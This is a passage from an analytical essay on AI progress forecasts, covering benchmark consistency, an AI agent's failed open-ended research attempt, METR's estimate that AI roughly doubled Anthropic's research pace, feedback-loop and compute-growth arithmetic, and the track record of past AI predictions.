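These results support the sceptics less than they seem to, because people also make mistakes on these questions. Single human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, and that was after the team had removed the questions that people found hardest. The raters didn't answer 16 times, but no one can get all 16 answers right more often than they get the first one right. If the variations are as hard for people as the originals, the raters could therefore have scored at most about 91% on the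 strict test, and probably much less. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. On these questions, the best model is at least as consistent as an ordinary person working quickly, even though Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to trip models up. The comparison is less relevant to skilled jobs, because professionals doing familiar work with time to check it are far more reliable.

The models also improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed the strict test on 16.6% of the question groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 7.6%. Claude's failures fell from 50.3% to 26.3% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If each upgrade halves the failures, it would take six or seven more after GPT-6.2 Astra for a model to pass on 99.9% of the groups. That fits Karpathy's description of steady work on one nine after another, though the upgrades are arriving much faster than he experienced at Tesla.

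Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining errors, and letting a model reason for longer barely helps with them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Between the same two versions, however, GPT's strict score on visual questions rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, and Claude's from 30.5% to 62.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic made these gains, by whatever method, without the wait for a breakthrough that the forum post expected. The post had called learning to see a research problem that scaling wouldn't solve.

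A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, fits the sceptics' account of generalization well. In these cases, the question had changed an important detail, but the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Learning during a project

The sceptics' best evidence from 2026 comes from longer, less clearly defined tasks. In METR's November tests, models had already done badly on tasks that need judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how such work goes wrong. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

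The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human researchers. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested good ideas on small, artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and carried on.

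This is roughly what one would expect from an AI with frozen skills. The agents had the necessary feedback for days and didn't learn much from it. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the failures on one of the questions. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew AI had written them, and both models are older than those that scored best on Humanity's First Exam. Some of the faults, such as not spending the budget, also look like ones developers could train away.

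Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The rejected papers are good evidence of a chasm, but a test run in a single summer can't show that it is growing. Repeating the test on newer models, as they plan to, would help show whether AI's judgement is improving slowly or not at all.

### Which abilities does AGI need?

Slow accumulation can reach AGI only if new methods keep adding enough capability and someone keeps funding research after progress becomes less exciting. Developers must also be able to build or work around the missing abilities one at a time. If they can do neither for even one ability that AGI needs, this path fails. In 2025, handling novelty and working reliably were plausible candidates for such an ability. After the results of 2026, learning quickly on the job is a much stronger candidate, because notes and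 retraining are poor substitutes for it when the work keeps changing.

Whether that ability is essential depends on what people mean by AGI.

| Definition of AGI | Could AI meet it without learning quickly on the job? |
|---|---|
| Matches the median person on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Probably |
| Matches skilled people at most cognitive work | Perhaps, with good notes and frequent retraining |
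| Matches or exceeds people on all or almost all cognitive tasks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Probably not, since many tasks involve learning something new |
| Learns quickly from little experience (*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*) | No, by definition |

The number of missing abilities AGI needs could change its arrival by decades. In the earlier example, six abilities each take 18 years to solve on average. If they are independent and any three are enough, AGI arrives after about 11 years on average. If it needs all six, it takes about 44. Two people who agree completely about the pace of research could therefore disagree for most of a career about whether progress is slow or stalled.

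Sutskever would judge AI by its ability to learn, and pointed out in the same interview that people start out without most of the skills they later use at work. On his view, AI that learned like a bright teenager could be more important than AI that already did most jobs. AI could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. It could match skilled people at most of today's work but be unable to learn new kinds of work, or it could learn anything quickly but not yet be qualified for any job when it is released.

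## Could AI-run research make up for slower growth in computing power?

AI now helps researchers build its successors, and in 2026 this seems to have sped up progress considerably at Anthropic. If the effect is as large as METR estimates, and it lasts, it would roughly make up for a halving of compute growth. It would fall well short of making up for an end to growth in chip spending, because faster research needs more compute too.

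### The feedback loop

A better AI can write code, set up experiments and analyse results faster, so researchers find improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next AI, which speeds up research again. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, although people still direct most of the work.

The loop is limited, and one reason is that experiments need compute. Researchers can't tell from reading the code whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare them. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the promising ones have to be tested on large models too. A researcher with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips has to test each idea on a smaller model or leave most of them untested.

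Ideas also get harder to find as algorithms improve, and a loop that speeds up research uses up the easy ones sooner.

Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement *q* times as large, so that the first leads to a second *q* times its size, a third *q*² times its size, and so on. If *q* is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − *q*) times the first. Progress is therefore 1.25 times as fast as it would be without this feedback if *q* is 0.2, and twice as fast if *q* is 0.5. It still depends on growth in compute and staff, because the feedback only multiplies what they contribute. If *q* is 1 or more, each improvement leads to another at least as large, so progress could continue or even accelerate after compute stopped growing.

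### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study but did not pay it.

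In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

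Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make later progress look like more of a speed-up than it was.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the change is real, because the internal models that came after Claude Mythos don't fit a pattern of one jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit that pattern. METR had the internal models' scores but did not test the models itself.

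Readers can't check most of this because METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been especially useful for judging what happens when compute growth slows. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

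Anthropic's own figures were similar, though. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

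### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less certain about everything else. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

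Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried far more of them. METR also heard of early signs that AI could do parts of model training on its own, but AI had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts without human help.

Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times as fast. METR treats this result as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the code each engineer contributes, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

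METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers better evidence, from a small pilot in which people tried to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure the speedup over working without AI, and making a program faster is an unusually well-defined research task. Still, the result shows that one generation of models can make the next round of work much faster.

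*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding covers a year for which Anthropic has already committed to heavy spending on computing power, so it is weak evidence about a company whose compute growth has slowed.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

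If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study or see its redacted parts.

If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to account for all of the speed-up. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit of progress a year each. To double the total to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had already contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because it is uncertain how big the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

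Better algorithms require computing power for research as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with no extra compute would then take four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. They would now be 2.3 times as good as on the old trend. If that made further progress take 30% more research, labour would have to rise by another factor of 1.3², or 1.7, bringing the required increase from 2.5², or 6.25, to more than ten. Her own rough estimate is also about ten, which she notes is close to what Anthropic's staff said in the polls.

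Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way. If AI keeps speeding researchers up, she argues, progress could compound very quickly, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies her first two steps to METR's range, assuming that compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past.

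| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The agreement with the staff polls is therefore weaker support than it looks, because many different poll results would have matched some version of the calculation.

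### Did Anthropic also use more research compute?

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster. Once AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, chips for testing them become more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

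Tadepalli uses a model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the company also expands its research compute tenfold, labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute contributes 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI, which reduces AI's share to 44% (0.55 × 80%) and gives compute 36%. The remaining 20% comes from other factors.

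The result depends on the cost of compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of research compute costs the same as the last, but admits this is probably false. If the cost rises as a company buys more, the company will expand its compute less and AI deserves more of the credit. The table shows this effect, calculated from the formula for a tenfold gain in labour productivity.

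| Cost of an extra unit after research compute doubles | Best expansion of research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 3.1 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 2 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 1.6 times | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli thinks cost is unlikely to rise as steeply as 2.5-fold with every doubling. But research compute must have been expensive to expand. Chips are scarce, and taking them from paying customers would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest that final training runs use so little compute that diverting it to experiments wouldn't add much. A tenfold expansion in a year therefore seems unlikely, and AI's share is probably higher than 44%.

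Tadepalli's main point still holds, because even a twofold expansion would have contributed to the speed-up. The point also undermines Cotra's tenfold estimate. If research compute grew in step with productivity, tripling both would be enough to make algorithms improve three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Whether AI "caused" a gain that needed both AI and extra chips is partly a matter of definition. METR may have credited AI with the whole gain because the chips would have been much less useful without it. But a forecast of what happens when compute growth slows has to separate AI's contribution from that of the chips, because the company would keep the AI but lose some of the growth in chips. Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how developers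 allocate their compute. Such figures from before and after October 2025 would do much to settle this dispute.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but thinks the effect is far too weak to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, his estimate puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only about 11% to 25% faster than without AI's help.

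Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, and that AI speeds up progress much less than impressive measures of its contribution suggest. A company whose engineers write eight times as much code does not get new models eight times as fast. He also argues that even steady progress takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to keep it from slowing.

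His essay came out in September 2026, nearly six weeks before METR's study, and one of his reasons was that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubled pace at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. That strength is consistent with METR's lowest estimate of 1.1, but not with its main estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who built the model that Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

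Still, a weak loop can produce a burst of fast progress. Suppose AI suddenly makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops getting more useful to them. Algorithms improve much faster for a while, but the easy ideas run out sooner, and the pace gradually falls back towards what growth in compute and staff can support. So we can't tell from one fast year how strong the loop is in the long run. Cotra makes the related point that the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

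Naam's conclusion about a runaway could therefore be right even if he underestimates the current speed-up. A sustained doubling would imply a strength of 0.5, half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind gave a much less dramatic account of its own research. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model at the time, had scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

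The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different six weeks later. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. AI had helped researchers design and tune the models, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

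These statements don't necessarily conflict. Three of the four models came out after the October report, so the pace may have changed. AI could also have been a major factor in keeping progress steady as ideas got harder to find. That would fit Naam's view that developers increasingly need better AI to maintain the same pace. A rapid series of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release several versions of similar technology close together.

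Anthropic and Google may also differ in how much they use AI for research, or in how they measure progress. Until more companies let outsiders compare their internal data, Anthropic's doubled pace is better evidence of what AI can do at one developer than of a change across the industry.

### If compute growth slows

Any loop that isn't self-sustaining multiplies progress from other inputs. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress is proportional to growth in compute, the multiplied pace falls by the same percentage as compute growth. The table shows the resulting pace relative to Anthropic's before October 2025, which is set to 1. The last column uses Nesov's case of flat spending, which would make progress almost four times slower.

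| Lasting effect of AI on research | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halves | Spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Naam's estimate (a strength of 0.1 to 0.2) | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| Tadepalli's 44% of a doubling | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| METR's 80% of a doubling | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Self-sustaining loop | Rises over time | Continues or rises | Continues or rises |

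On METR's estimates, if growth in compute halved, AI would keep progress close to its old pace, but that would still be half the pace of 2026. Google's steady index best fits the top two rows, where AI makes up for little of the lost growth.

These figures assume that AI's effect lasts, which it will do only if AI keeps making researchers more productive. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms have been improving threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. If compute growth then falls to twofold, algorithms have to improve sixfold a year to make up the difference, which is about 1.6 times the previous exponential rate. With Tadepalli's weights, this would take 2.4 times as much research labour immediately, 4.3 times as much after one year and 13 times as much after three, because research compute falls further behind its old path each year. If each doubling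 in the quality of algorithms also made further progress 25% harder, it would take 6.4 times as much labour after one year and 45 times as much after three.

A fixed tenfold gain in productivity would therefore maintain the old pace of progress for one and a half to two and a half years. After that, progress would slow unless AI became even more useful to researchers.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. Efficiency gains ease this competition, because on Epoch AI's estimates the supply of AI labour is growing much faster than the chips' raw computing power. Experiments benefit less from these gains, because testing a new training method still requires training models.

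When compute growth slows may matter more than exactly how much AI speeds up research in 2026. Compute growth will probably not slow sharply until around 2029, which leaves about three more years for AI's contribution to research to grow. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. If that happened, AI labour would be so abundant that compute for experiments would largely set the pace. Progress would then depend on how much AI could learn from each experiment, which none of these studies has measured.

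## What does each view predict?

A stall, a slower path, a continued exponential and an acceleration would all look much alike until about 2028. Most people who forecast a slower path expect it to begin when growth in computing power slows, so until then their predictions are nearly the same as those of people who expect the exponential to continue. The best early evidence will probably come from work that needs judgement, because AI could fall behind on such work while its time horizon on programming tasks kept doubling on schedule.

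So far, extending recent trends has worked better than predicting that progress would stall or that human-level AI was imminent. However, this method can't predict when a trend will end.

### The predictions side by side

The boldest dated forecasts are about acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

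In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks AI could plausibly do all AI research by itself in 2028, but expects progress to slow after about 2030 unless something new turns up. He argues that by then AI will use so much of the world's chip and memory output that developers can't keep growing by taking supplies from phones, games and ordinary computers. In *2026 Predictions*, Yoon expected the AI bubble to burst in 2026 without stopping progress at the leading developers.

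The table sets these beside other forecasts. A dagger (†) marks an inference, as opposed to a published forecast or trend.

| | Stall | Slower path | Continued exponential | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (grew 1.8-fold in 2026) | Falls and stays low† | Growth ends around 2029 (Nesov) | Keeps growing to 2030 (Epoch AI) | Keeps growing, but matters less† |
| Revenue per unit of compute | Falls† | Holds steady or falls slowly† | Holds steady or rises† | Rises steeply† |
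| Doubling time of horizons (3.6 months in late 2026) | Lengthens without limit, with horizons levelling off from mid-2026 (Ge and colleagues) | Doubles if compute growth halves, from about 2028 (Whitfill and colleagues) | Stays the same† | Each doubling is 10% shorter (Hobbs and colleagues) |
| Capability index | Flattens† | Rises about 7 points a year if compute growth halves† | Rises 14 points a year, as it has since September 2024 (Epoch AI) | Rises faster every year† |
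| Price of a fixed capability | Falls for some years, then levels off† | Falls more slowly† | Falls five- to tenfold a year (Epoch AI) | Falls faster† |
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Barely improve† | Improve, but fall further behind benchmarks (Naam) | Improve as fast as programming† | AI outdoes the best human researchers in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Capability after a market crash | Stops improving within a few years† | Improves at a quarter to half the old pace† | Keeps improving (Yoon) | Improves faster, using existing chips† |

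The spending row may be the first that can be checked. If spending grew only 1.35-fold a year, as some forecasts imply for 2027, and chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year, purchases of computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizons would eventually double every 5.2 months instead of every 3.6.

### What would tell the outcomes apart?

The next table extends the best models' horizon along five paths, assuming it was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It counts a working year as 2,080 hours.

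| Path | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall (an S-curve with a ceiling of 500 hours) | 270 hours | 3 months |
| Slower path (each doubling takes 30% longer) | 290 hours | 10 months |
| Slower path (the doubling time doubles in January 2028) | 520 hours | 2.5 years |
| Continued exponential | 520 hours | 25 years |
| Acceleration (each doubling is 10% shorter) | 840 hours | no finite value |

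At the end of 2027, the five paths' predictions are within a factor of about three of each other, while METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview alone spans a factor of more than six. Combining results from many models would help, but one year of data is unlikely to distinguish a stall from a slower path. By the end of 2029, the differences would be very large.

By then the time horizon may be a poor measure of ability. Cotra points out that a one-hour programming task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project can be divided fairly well. If long projects are mostly made up of shorter tasks, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some AIs managing others. Horizons would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly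 might itself be a two-month task.

A market crash alone would be weak evidence for either view. Investors might leave because models had stopped improving, which would be a stall, or because models were improving too slowly to justify their prices. Yoon thinks the best models would keep improving regardless, because building data centres isn't the main limit on research. That is doubtful, since research seems to depend heavily on compute, but developers could still use the chips they already had. The order of events would be better evidence. Capability flattening before the crash would suggest a stall, while capability still rising, but more slowly, two or three years after funding ran short would suggest a slower path.

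The price of a fixed capability is no better as a test, because rivals would keep copying the best models and making them cheaper even if the best models never improved again. A more useful measure would be the cost of AI relative to a person on the longest tasks the AI can do. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that this ratio was rising, but withdrew the claim after an analysis of METR's tasks found that it had stayed at around 3%. If the ratio climbed towards 100%, longer time horizons would have little practical value.

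Chip rents are a quick guide to revenue per unit of compute. Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling each year. Customers evidently found more valuable uses for old chips, which is hard to reconcile with a stall at that time. But the rise in rents is consistent with the other three outcomes, and a shortage of new chips also pushes rents up.

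The row on tasks that are hard to verify is the most useful. If AI improved exponentially at programming but hardly at all at running a business, METR's graph could still show an exponential trend while progress towards AGI stalled. Wiblin describes several attempts to measure how well AI does this kind of work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. Its makers think a good human player could pass $60,000.

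AI agents have done worse at running real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three, mostly because of rent. The café's AI got an electricity supplier and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. Many cafés run by people fail too, so these losses don't count heavily against the AIs. A steady profit would be strong evidence against a stall, and Wiblin says it would change his mind considerably.

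He adds that nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing. Naam comes closest to measuring it. His figures imply that at 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's own research work was only about 12 minutes in September 2026. If OpenAI and Google kept publishing such figures for a year or two, they would show whether performance on real work was following the benchmarks after a delay or falling further behind.

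Forecasters can also say beforehand what would change their minds. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely a rapid acceleration would be after various hypothetical test results. Answering in advance makes it harder for forecasters to explain away an awkward result later. Lifland and colleagues have given themselves a similar test, because we will know by the end of 2027 whether the superhuman researcher they forecast has arrived.

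### Predictions of a wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known early claim that deep learning was nearing its limits in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that AI was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because models larger than GPT-3 were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He expected progress to require a return to symbols and explicit rules, citing a contest in the computer game NetHack that a purely rule-based program had won by three to one.

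OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after Marcus's essay and GPT-4 within about a year of it. GPT-4 was a neural network like its predecessors, but much better at reasoning. Marcus was right that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observations that may not last. But he gave no date and no score that models would fail to reach, so his essay can't be graded precisely. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he says the essay claimed that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, which is still an open question.

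In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had hoped. The reports were largely right about the gains from making models bigger. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year on its index, compared with 14 for the best models overall. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the reports. Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, so AI progress was speeding up when many people concluded it was slowing down.

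Marcus and the 2024 reports both gave good evidence that one method was having problems. Forecasting a stall would also have required evidence that no other method would replace it, which is much harder to get.

### Predictions from inside the industry

AI's leading figures have more often overestimated the pace of progress than underestimated it. Marcus recalls in Nautilus that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. Six years later, according to Marcus, AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist.

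The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three more failed predictions, all about 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than people, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. Around the middle of 2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to Wiblin, and Anthropic probably relies on AI more than most companies do. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, but much closer on the direction than someone who expected AI coding to remain a novelty.

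Anthropic's official forecast, which it gave the US government in March 2025, is that AI will match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. After the Riemann proof, the forecast looks reasonable for mathematics but much too early for most other disciplines, though it has a few months left.

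People inside AI companies see new models before anyone else, which should make them better at short-range forecasts. But they also have products to sell and may judge progress by the tasks where AI is strongest. Their claims are some evidence that a fast path to AGI is possible, but not of when AGI will arrive.

### Tournaments and markets

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did equally well overall.

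The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored far higher than either group had expected on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

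The benchmarks mostly rose together, so this was closer to one large surprise than to many separate mistakes. Still, it suggests that general forecasting skill helps little when a field changes faster than its history would lead people to expect. Superforecasters often start from how often similar things have happened, and in 2022 there was hardly any precedent for the progress that followed.

Financial forecasts from both sides have been wrong. At the start of 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash highly likely, and Yoon expected a market correction, or even a full collapse, that year. Technology shares fell sharply in October, but investors were still eager to buy Anthropic shares in November. The warnings about high prices may still prove right, since a bubble can last for years after people notice it.

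In July, Wiblin wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year. In the autumn the figure was not much more than half that, so they will probably fall well short. Anthropic's revenue had recently been growing at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year and bring it level with world output in early 2028. Wiblin warned that these rates were measured over very short periods. Revenue can jump when a product becomes useful to a new group of customers, so it is hard to predict the next few months from a few months of such growth.

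### Extending the trend

In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt pushed back his forecasts in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought AI time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. He now expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

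Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes, that rate gives a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours on METR's revised tasks. The best models reached about 40 hours. Greenblatt had noticed that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, but thought this might reflect a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3. A reader asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model, and that concern now seems reasonable.

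Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026 and abandoned it within two months. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because the pace might have picked up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 was released, with a horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

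November's figure of about 40 hours is well above her first median and well below her second. If the pace holds, horizons will reach roughly 50 hours by the end of the year. Her correction relied heavily on METR's very noisy estimate for Opus 4.6.

Extending the recent trend would have given a more accurate forecast than Greenblatt's or Cotra's. Later in January, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would grow to 36 hours by November 2026. Greenblatt and Cotra both gave weight to the slower long-run average, which would have been sensible if the speed-up had been noise. However, this is only one good result over one year, and the same method would miss the slowdown that Nesov expects around 2029 until well after it had begun.

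### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published an unusually full record of its changing forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) goes back to 2018, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) continues the record. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than matching skilled people at most of them.

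| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
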